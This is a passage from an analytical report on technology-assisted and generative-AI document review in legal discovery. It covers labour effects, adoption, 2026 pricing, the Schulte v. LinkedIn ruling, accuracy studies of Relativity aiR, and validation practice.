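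| Other partly automatable tasks | 11.2% | 19% | 2.1% |
| Everything else | 56.0% | 5% | 2.8% |

The savings add up to just under 14%, and Remus and Levy report 13%. They expected firms to adopt the technology over about five years, which would reduce demand for lawyers' hours by 2.5% a year if the amount of legal work stayed the same.

Document review contributes only about a quarter of the total. Legal analysis contributes more, although the evidence for its 19% reduction is weaker. Remus and Levy took the 19% from a study of how a large bank processed exceptions, and the 5% from a study of electronic medical records. If software saved 5% of the time spent on legal analysis instead, the total would fall from almost 14% to just under 10%. The 13% is therefore better read as an illustration than as a measurement. Axios reported it alongside McKinsey's finding that 23% of a lawyer's job could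 be automated, but McKinsey's figure is not a reduction in billed hours.

Document review took up only 4.1% of the time billed by large firms' own lawyers, so software could not have eliminated many of their jobs by taking it over. WGBH's *From Post-it Notes to Algorithms* (2017), a report on how review by hand was disappearing, cites roughly the same percentage. Remus and Levy thought outsourcing was a likelier reason for the low share than software. Document review already took up just 6% of large firms' billed time in 2012, when courts were only starting to accept trained software. The fall from 6% to 4.1% doesn't show a trend, because the clients in the data changed from year to year.

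The invoices also left out contract lawyers, the temporary staff who had taken over much of the reading. They were most at risk of being replaced by the software, so the estimate provides very little information about the group that the 2011 forecast fit best.

### What happened to the jobs

Legal employment as a whole did not collapse. In a 2016 article that ComplexDiscovery excerpted, the economist James Bessen used Census Bureau data to show that the United States had gained more than 50,000 paralegal and legal-support jobs since 2000, and that these jobs had grown faster than the labour force. *Robot Lawyers* (2019), an article in the *Arizona Law Review*, reports that lawyers' employment and wages had grown steadily for twenty years.

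Remus and Levy note that the 250 largest American firms laid off 5,259 lawyers in 2009, about 4% of the total. Trained software was probably not the cause, because the layoffs followed the financial crisis and came three years before Da Silva Moore.

National totals can hide a loss of reviewing jobs because they combine reviewers with every other kind of lawyer. The evidence on contract reviewers is anecdotal and contradictory. Keeling and colleagues quote the Posse List, a job site for contract lawyers, as saying that the need for large numbers of reviewers had "dwindled" as technology improved, while demand for specialists had grown. They also cite a 2014 report that more than 14,000 contract lawyers on the site were looking for work. That could mean there were fewer reviewing jobs, or that more unemployed lawyers were competing for the same jobs. People who managed discovery for companies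 told Remus and Levy that software had replaced contract lawyers in parts of the work, but that growing document volumes had kept overall employment of contract lawyers steady.

Both accounts could be true of different employers. Growth in the volume of documents also makes it hard to measure the software's effect on jobs. Suppose a case in 2005 has 1 million documents and reviewers read all of them at 50 an hour, which takes 20,000 hours. A similar case in 2015 has 5 million, and software selects 1 million for people to read. The reviewers still work 20,000 hours, so nobody has lost a job, but reading everything would have taken another 80,000 hours.

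Not all of those 80,000 hours can be counted as work that software took from lawyers, because without it the party might have used narrower keywords, hired cheaper lawyers abroad or settled the case. One company lawyer told FTI Technology, a discovery vendor, that an investigation with 1.6 million documents and a three-week deadline "could not have been done" without the software. Verizon had needed 225 lawyers and about four months for a review of the same size. To separate the effects of software, outsourcing and growth in email, researchers would need records of documents, reviewers' hours and methods for the same companies over many years. The employment totals contain none of these, and RAND's cost data do not follow companies over time.

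### Why adoption was slow

None of the eight companies in the RAND study was using predictive coding for review. At the end of 2011, Pace and Zakaras could find no publicised case, with the parties and court named, in which anyone had used it. Practical Law's *E-Discovery Bulletin* (2014) said that the software had caught on "somewhat slowly" but would soon become standard practice. In an undated survey by FTI Technology, 54% of participants had used it, mostly in pilot projects, and 91% of those users called the project successful. The 54% figure does not distinguish a firm that ran one trial from a firm that uses the software in every case, and FTI had an interest in a favourable result. In 2020, Keeling and colleagues wrote that many firms used predictive coding for large reviews, but they gave no percentage.

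Fear of a court challenge best explains the slow adoption in the early years. Searching by keyword was ordinary practice, but the first lawyer to use trained software would have to defend it without a precedent. David Lewis, one of the Legal Track's organisers, wrote in a comment on Language Log in 2011 that everyone was "somewhat nervously waiting for judicial guidance". Practical Law and Remus and Levy both describe growing use after courts began to approve the software in 2012, which fits this explanation.

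Disputes over disclosure may have discouraged other companies from using it later, but they came too late to explain why RAND's companies had avoided it. MSL had to show its opponents non-responsive documents that it could normally have kept private. A company with embarrassing but irrelevant emails might reasonably pay for a more expensive review to avoid that, though how many did so is unknown.

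Lawyers who bill by the hour also lose income when a review takes less time. Remus and Levy add that partners in a law firm pay for new technology out of their own profits. Outside law firms received the largest share of review spending in 45 of the 49 RAND cases with figures for it, and Pace and Zakaras thought the firms might resist the software to protect that income. This incentive probably delayed adoption, but it can't be the whole explanation, because large companies choose their lawyers and pay the bills. The companies in the study were already taking more control of the first reading of documents and giving some of it to vendors and specialist firms.

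For small cases, the cost of training and testing the software is enough to explain why parties didn't use it. Suppose a case has 5,000 documents, which reviewers could read in 100 hours at 50 documents an hour. The two random samples in Da Silva Moore alone totaled 4,798 documents, so a party that copied that protocol would save almost nothing. Continuous active learning would avoid the separate training but not the sampling. RAND recommended the software mainly for productions at least as large as those in its study. Those were large cases, so the cost of training does not explain why the companies in the study weren't using the software.

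### Prices in 2026

Generative AI has changed the price comparison because vendors can now charge per document for a program's decisions, much as they would for a lawyer's. The *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey* (Robinson, 2026) received 47 responses between August and November 2026. Of these, 23 gave a price range per document for both generative AI review and on-site review by lawyers. In 18 of those responses, the range for AI was entirely below the range for lawyers. In another three the two ranges met at 50 cents, and the last two could not be ranked.

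The result for lawyers working remotely was less decisive: 15 of 24 responses put the AI in an entirely lower price range. No response put it in a higher range than either kind of lawyer. But the figures come from a questionnaire rather than invoices, and the sample was small. Robinson discloses that he is also chief marketing officer of HaystackID, which sells both kinds of review, and that some respondents had ties to the company.

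Use of AI-assisted review is still uneven. ComplexDiscovery's *A Complete Analysis of the Winter 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey*, which covers the 53 responses to the survey's previous edition, found that a meaningful share of practitioners had not tried it.

A lower price per document does not guarantee a cheaper review, because the client may have to pay for more documents. In a British price list valid from March 2026, the discovery company Epiq (2026) charges £0.37 for each document loaded into its AI review system, or £370,000 for a collection of one million. If lawyers using continuous active learning could find enough of the responsive documents by reading 100,000 at £1 each, their reading would cost £100,000, plus the cost of the software. The AI would be much cheaper than having lawyers read the whole collection (£1 million), but more expensive than continuous active learning unless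 the client removed most of the documents before loading them.

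## Large language models as reviewers under the older rules: Schulte v. LinkedIn, 2026

Lawyers can describe in writing what makes a document responsive and have a large language model apply that description to each document. The model does not need to learn from lawyers' decisions in the same case. On 30 June 2026 Laurel Beeler, a federal magistrate judge in California, declined to restrict LinkedIn's use of such a model in *Schulte v. LinkedIn Corp.* Andrew Peck, the retired judge who decided *Da Silva Moore*, and Reema Holz, his colleague at the law firm DLA Piper, consider her ruling the first by a federal court to accept generative AI for the final decision on responsiveness, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*.

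### Instructions instead of examples

LinkedIn used Relativity aiR, which runs on OpenAI models hosted by Microsoft. For each document it returns a recommended label, a reason, and citations to the text. Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, describe how lawyers should run a review with this kind of tool. Three of the five work for Relativity, but the steps would suit a competitor's product too:

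1. Lawyers who know the case write the instructions.
2. They try them on a small, varied set of documents, read the model's labels and reasons, and revise the instructions.
3. They label a random sample of the collection themselves and use it to estimate the model's recall and precision.
4. If the results are good enough, the model labels everything else. If not, the lawyers return to step 2.

The instructions resemble the protocol that law firms already write for human reviewers. According to *Beyond the Bar*, that protocol can run from a few pages to dozens and includes background on the case. The trial set in step 2 can be very small. EDRM's *Case Study* describes a project to organise documents by subject in which a specialist picked 10 to 15 examples for each issue.

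Suppose the instructions ask for documents about a company's compliance with the rules on selling opioids. The model marks an invitation to a sales meeting as responsive because the invitation names an opioid. The lawyer adds a sentence to the instructions saying that a mention of sales is not enough, then runs the model again. With a classifier, the lawyer would have labelled the invitation non-responsive without stating the rule, and the program would have lowered the weights of the invitation's words.

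| | Trained classifier | Instructed model |
|---|---|---|
| How lawyers convey what is responsive | They label hundreds or thousands of documents | They write instructions |
| How they correct an error | They label more documents and retrain | They reword the instructions and run the model again |
| What they get for each document | A score | A category, a reason and citations |
| How they select more documents | They lower the cut-off to any point in the ranking | They include another category or change the instructions |
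| How they test the result | They judge a random sample | They judge a random sample |

When recall is too low, a team with a ranking can read a little further down the list. But Cormack and Grossman found only two usable settings for aiR in the data they examined, one that included the documents aiR had called marginal or had failed to process, and one that excluded them.

Writing instructions for a model can take as long as training a classifier. Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026) describes a project with about 500,000 documents. A lawyer had to work out whether each law firm, lawyer and outside party in the emails was on the client's side. The model needed this information because sharing legal advice with an opponent can end the privilege. The work took almost two weeks, which is about how long it takes to train a classifier.

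### What the LinkedIn plaintiffs asked for

Subscribers to LinkedIn's paid service had accused the company of monopolising its market. An order governing discovery required each side to disclose whether it would use technology-assisted review to filter out non-responsive documents. On 15 May 2026 LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings and said it would run aiR on the documents that matched. When they asked for more information, LinkedIn said that it had used no seed set, that aiR would make the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people would check samples from each category. The searches left 204,444 documents for aiR to review.

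Toal, Chepiga and Gotler (2026), in *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, list the three orders the plaintiffs wanted:

- LinkedIn must not use search strings to remove documents before aiR reviewed them.
- It must run aiR on all the files of the 19 employees whose documents the parties had agreed to search.
- It must disclose its elusion estimates, its error rate and the number of people checking aiR's decisions.

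Beeler refused all three. The plaintiffs had a reasonable concern about the search strings, because aiR can't find documents that the strings exclude. LinkedIn's checks would not reveal those omissions, since it planned to sample only documents that aiR had classified.

But the plaintiffs had not argued that any of the 25 search strings was too narrow, and had not objected when they received them. Beeler wrote that evidence of narrow strings might have justified their concern, according to passages quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026). She also considered the burden on LinkedIn. Two employees' files came to about 800 gigabytes, so the files of all 19 would mean several terabytes to process, store and partly review by hand. She followed earlier decisions that had allowed parties to apply search terms before using trained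 software. She told the two sides to discuss the strings and let the plaintiffs come back to court if they could not agree.

The burden argument depends partly on price and could weaken as models get cheaper. The ruling still allows a later court to weigh the same request differently if the files are smaller or the plaintiffs can point to a bad search string.

Beeler refused the request for accuracy figures because LinkedIn had already disclosed more than the discovery order required and the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in its production. They had pointed only to the number of documents going to aiR, which she did not think was enough. Courts generally disfavour "discovery on discovery", in which one party investigates how the other searched.

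The second reason puts the plaintiffs in a difficult position, because they need evidence of missing documents before they can ask for the sampling results, and only LinkedIn can sample the documents it discards. Sometimes a gap is visible, such as a reply without the email it answers, but a review that missed a third of the responsive documents at random might leave few such clues. Other courts have required more. In 2025 a judge made Express Scripts follow the Broiler Chicken protocol because the company had not shown that its own test was reasonable.

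Toal and colleagues say LinkedIn's sampling and validation made its process defensible. LinkedIn had described the sampling, but the plaintiffs were in court partly because they had no results from it. The ruling therefore provides no evidence of how accurate aiR was.

### Why the judge treated the model as technology-assisted review

The discovery order had one provision for technology that filtered out non-responsive documents, and LinkedIn had disclosed aiR under it. Beeler called aiR "a form of Technology Assisted Review" and applied the existing rules. Toal and colleagues point out that she did not announce that she was approving generative AI or give it extra scrutiny.

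This makes sense if software is judged by what it does. Like a classifier, aiR divides a collection into documents to hand over and documents to discard, and lawyers can measure its recall in the same way. DLA Piper (2026), Peck's firm, sees the ruling as a sign that courts may regard generative tools as the next stage of technology they have accepted for more than a decade. WilmerHale, in *Old Rules, New Tools* (2026), goes further, reading it as an indication of how courts in general will treat these tools. That is a lot to infer from one magistrate judge's order, which binds no other court.

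The plaintiffs also never challenged LinkedIn's plan to let aiR make the final decisions. In Da Silva Moore, the software chose which documents MSL's lawyers would read, and they checked everything before handing it over. Under LinkedIn's plan, people would check only samples for responsiveness. American lawyers must still sign a certification that they made a reasonable inquiry before responding to a request. ComplexDiscovery argues that a lawyer who hasn't read most of the documents will have to justify that signature by explaining the instructions, the sampling and the test results. The order does not describe how LinkedIn would check for privileged documents.

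In December 2025, England's Competition Appeal Tribunal was more cautious in *Gormsen v. Meta Platforms*, neither requiring nor prohibiting AI-assisted review. ComplexDiscovery, citing the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the tribunal considered such review generally acceptable as a supplement to human review with rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle a case of that complexity.

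Parties can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing on terms first. ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) mentions *James v. Cerebras Systems*, in which the parties agreed on a protocol that treats generative AI as its own category of review. An agreement written for classifiers may cover a seed set that does not exist and omit the instructions that now serve the same purpose.

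### Comparisons with reviewers and classifiers

The Redgrave study of opioid litigation documents provides the most detailed recent evidence. It compared active learning by a team of 24 reviewers with aiR working without human filtering. The gold standard was one expert's blind judgements of 1,000 random documents. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, and the numbers of documents selected are estimated from the sample.

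| | Active learning with reviewers | aiR |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 64% (52% to 75%) | 88% (78% to 94%) |
| Precision | 39% (30% to 48%) | 29% (23% to 35%) |
| Documents selected | about 5,400 | about 10,100 |
| Hours of human work | 1,123 | 18 |

Keeling presents this as a 98% reduction in human hours. The saving would be smaller if lawyers then read the documents aiR selected. At the reviewers' speed of roughly 30 to 40 documents an hour, that would add 250 to 330 hours to the 18 already spent, reducing the saving to between 69% and 76%. As Cormack and Grossman showed, letting those reviewers filter aiR's choices would also remove its advantage in recall.

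The difference in recall may also come from different ideas of what was responsive. The reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert accepted, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the reviewers accepted, leaving an overlap of 32%. With its narrower setting, aiR had an overlap of 42% with the expert, which suggests it followed the expert's reading of the request better than the reviewers did. But its broader setting, which it needed to reach 88% recall, had an overlap of only 28%. Cormack and Grossman's classifier, trained on the reviewers' decisions, had an overlap of 36% with the expert, slightly higher than the reviewers' own.

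Keeling says that low prevalence, about 7% in this collection, reduces precision for any method, but prevalence is even lower in many real collections. In the sample, aiR selected about 160 of the 927 non-responsive documents, or 17%. If it selected the same share of non-responsive documents in a collection where 1% of the documents were responsive, its precision would be about 5%. The additional non-responsive documents in such a collection might be easier to reject, but somebody would need to test that before running the model on a much larger collection.

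Neither Keeling's summary nor Cimplifi's *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) states who paid for the study. Relativity sells both programs in the comparison. Cimplifi, which supplied the reviewers, calls itself neutral but also sells AI-supported review. It did not tell the reviewers that they were part of a study, which was a useful precaution. The price of aiR is also missing. Cormack and Grossman asked Relativity how much use a subscription includes and what it charges for additional use, but the company declined to give figures.

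*Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, a smaller study by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, compared aiR's labels with those of human reviewers on 1,600 documents from a company's earlier legal matter. An excerpt released before publication gives 89% recall and 85% precision, while the final abstract gives 83.9% and 84.7%. Every disagreement with the human labels counted as an error by aiR, so these figures measure how well aiR reproduced the earlier review and can't show whether it was better than the reviewers. Results were more mixed when aiR sorted documents by legal issue.

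A third result is far more favourable to the models. Ahmadia and colleagues cite research by Omrani and colleagues in which a generative system had 96% recall and human reviewers had about 55%. As in the Redgrave study, the size of the gap depends on whose judgements counted as correct.

*Leveraging Hybrid Generative AI +Technology-Assisted Review Workflows to Reduce Review Populations*, a case study by the vendor HaystackID, reports 95.58% recall and 90% precision for a process that combined aiR with older software. Of the 891,527 documents in the collection, 142,915 (16%) never went to aiR, many because they had too little or too much text. Lawyers have to review such documents in some other way, and a recall figure for the model alone would leave them out. The case study did not compare the process with another method on the same documents.

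### Invented and unsupported answers

Legal research tools can cite a case that does not exist, or a real case that does not support the answer. This problem hardly arises when software only labels documents. The best-known measurement is still the Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues, with tests from 2024. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or its source did not support it. On about 200 legal questions, the hallucination rate was roughly 17% for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, and 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database.

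These rates describe old products, so they can't be assumed to hold for the tools of late 2026. LegalHalluLens tested newer models, but on contracts rather than legal research. The 2024 results still show that searching real sources reduced the problem without eliminating it.

Errors of this kind still reach the courts. In *13th Annual UF Law E-Discovery Conference* (Journal of Technology Law & Policy, 2026), William Matthewman, the chief federal magistrate judge in southern Florida, describes a "plethora" of fabricated material in state and federal filings. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, a judge penalised a lawyer who had not read any of the cases cited in his filing. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, an expert's sworn statement cited academic articles that did not exist. Florida's Supreme Court has since changed its rules so that anyone who signs a court filing vouches that the authorities in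 it exist and are accurately cited. Incidents like these can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without such mistakes.

In document review, the model labels documents already in the collection, so it can invent only its reason for a label. A program can check that a quotation appears in the document, but the quotation may not justify the conclusion. Cameron cites Maura Grossman's point that a citation shows that the model used the right document, but not that the model understood it. He adds that the Redgrave study tested only yes-or-no labels, although lawyers use the same products to write summaries and chronologies, which have no simple answer key.

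Companies are also selling help with privilege decisions before publishing evidence of its accuracy. Amazon announced legal features for its Quick software on 30 November 2026 and told reporters that the features would support privilege assessment, but that lawyers would make the final decision. Robinson (2026), in *AWS Quick legal launch pitches privilege assessment without accuracy figures*, notes that neither Amazon nor its partner Epiq gave an error rate for privilege assessment. Robinson's employer competes with Epiq, but anyone can read the announcements to confirm that they give no error rate.

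### Older weaknesses that instructions can avoid

A language model given written instructions can start without examples of responsive documents, which helps when they are rare. The instructions can also describe a kind of document that nobody has found yet, which a classifier trained on the results of a narrow keyword search may never learn to recognise.

The models also depend less on exact words, because their general knowledge of English lets them connect "accident" with "unfortunate situation", one of the phrases that the STAIRS searchers missed. The Redgrave request was a demanding test of this ability, because a document about opioid sales was responsive only if it also concerned compliance with federal rules.

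Reviewers' mistakes have less opportunity to spread when a large language model works from instructions, because it does not learn from their decisions. In the Redgrave study, reviewers rejected responsive documents, and those decisions became training examples for the classifier. A language model also applies one set of instructions to the whole collection, whereas 24 reviewers may each read the protocol differently. But a badly worded instruction affects every document it covers.

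Lawyers can also estimate the model's accuracy before paying for a full review. As Ahmadia and colleagues point out, older methods usually require a firm to train reviewers or a classifier first. If an instructed model fails on the sample, the lawyers can change the instructions and have lost little. They also have no seed set of non-responsive documents to disclose, and disclosing those sets was a major source of disputes over classifiers. An opponent may ask to see the instructions, and companies may resist that too. Redgrave has kept its instructions confidential.

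### Where the older checks need additions

Blind random sampling works for an instructed model, as it does for a classifier or a team of lawyers, because it tests the result of the review regardless of the method used. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend that when a review combines several methods, lawyers draw one sample from the whole collection. In a case like LinkedIn's, this sample would include documents that the search strings had removed, but it would have to be large because responsive documents would be rarer in the full collection than among the search results.

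The validation sample stops being a fair test if lawyers use it to improve the instructions. They can add a sentence for each document the model got wrong until the model labels the whole sample correctly, without improving its performance on the rest of the collection. Ahmadia and colleagues therefore advise keeping the validation sample separate from documents used for tuning. They also advise that the person writing the instructions should not have judged the control documents or seen their contents.

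Drawing a new sample after each revision is better but does not fully solve the problem. Suppose a model's true recall is 70%, the lawyers want 80%, and each sample has 50 responsive documents. To pass, the model must find at least 40 of the 50, and it has about an 8% chance of doing so by luck. If the lawyers keep revising the instructions without improving recall and test the model on five new samples, the chance that it passes at least once is about 34% (1 − 0.92⁵). A final sample, used once after the last revision, would avoid this. Reporting the number of earlier attempts would help the other side judge the result.

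A change in the model could also make the test out of date. Relativity's tool depends on another company's hosted model, which the supplier can replace or adjust while the lawyers' instructions stay the same. A recall estimate from March would then be a poor guide to recall on documents labelled in May. The Redgrave accounts by Keeling and by Cormack and Grossman do not name the model version, so another researcher could not be sure of repeating the test with the same one. Lawyers can reduce the risk by recording the version and rerunning the validation sample after any change. Even an unchanged model may label a few documents differently on a second run, although Ahmadia and colleagues maintain that a model set to choose its most likely response is more consistent than a human team.

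The model's reasons make errors easier to find, but they can also influence the person checking them. After the blind test in the Redgrave study, the expert looked again at 151 documents that he had rejected and aiR had selected, this time with aiR's reasons and citations. He changed ten to responsive and, according to Cameron, another six to borderline. Keeling credits aiR with helping the expert find the ten. Cameron replies that nobody tested whether the reasons were correct or merely persuasive.

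The second look could also only improve aiR's scores, because it considered only whether documents that aiR had selected should change from non-responsive to responsive. With the ten changes, aiR's recall would rise from 88% to 89% and its precision from 29% to 33%. The headline results rightly use the blind decisions. A fairer second look would also include documents that both the model and the expert had marked responsive, with arguments for rejecting them. A second expert would then judge the disputed documents without seeing any reasons.

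Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a blind first pass, followed by a second in which the checker sees the original classifications and logs every change. The log is valuable because it preserves the blind results. If a party reports only the second-pass figures, its opponent can't tell how much of the agreement came from the model's explanations.

Cormack and Grossman warn that results on the opioid documents, a public test collection, may not apply to an unknown case because the lawsuits received so much press coverage. A language model may have learned about the companies, people and accusations during training, or even have processed some of the documents. A word-count classifier starts without this knowledge. The 1,600 documents in the smaller study by Keeling and colleagues came from a client's own legal matter, which makes this advantage less likely, but outside researchers can't rerun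 the test because the client keeps the documents private.
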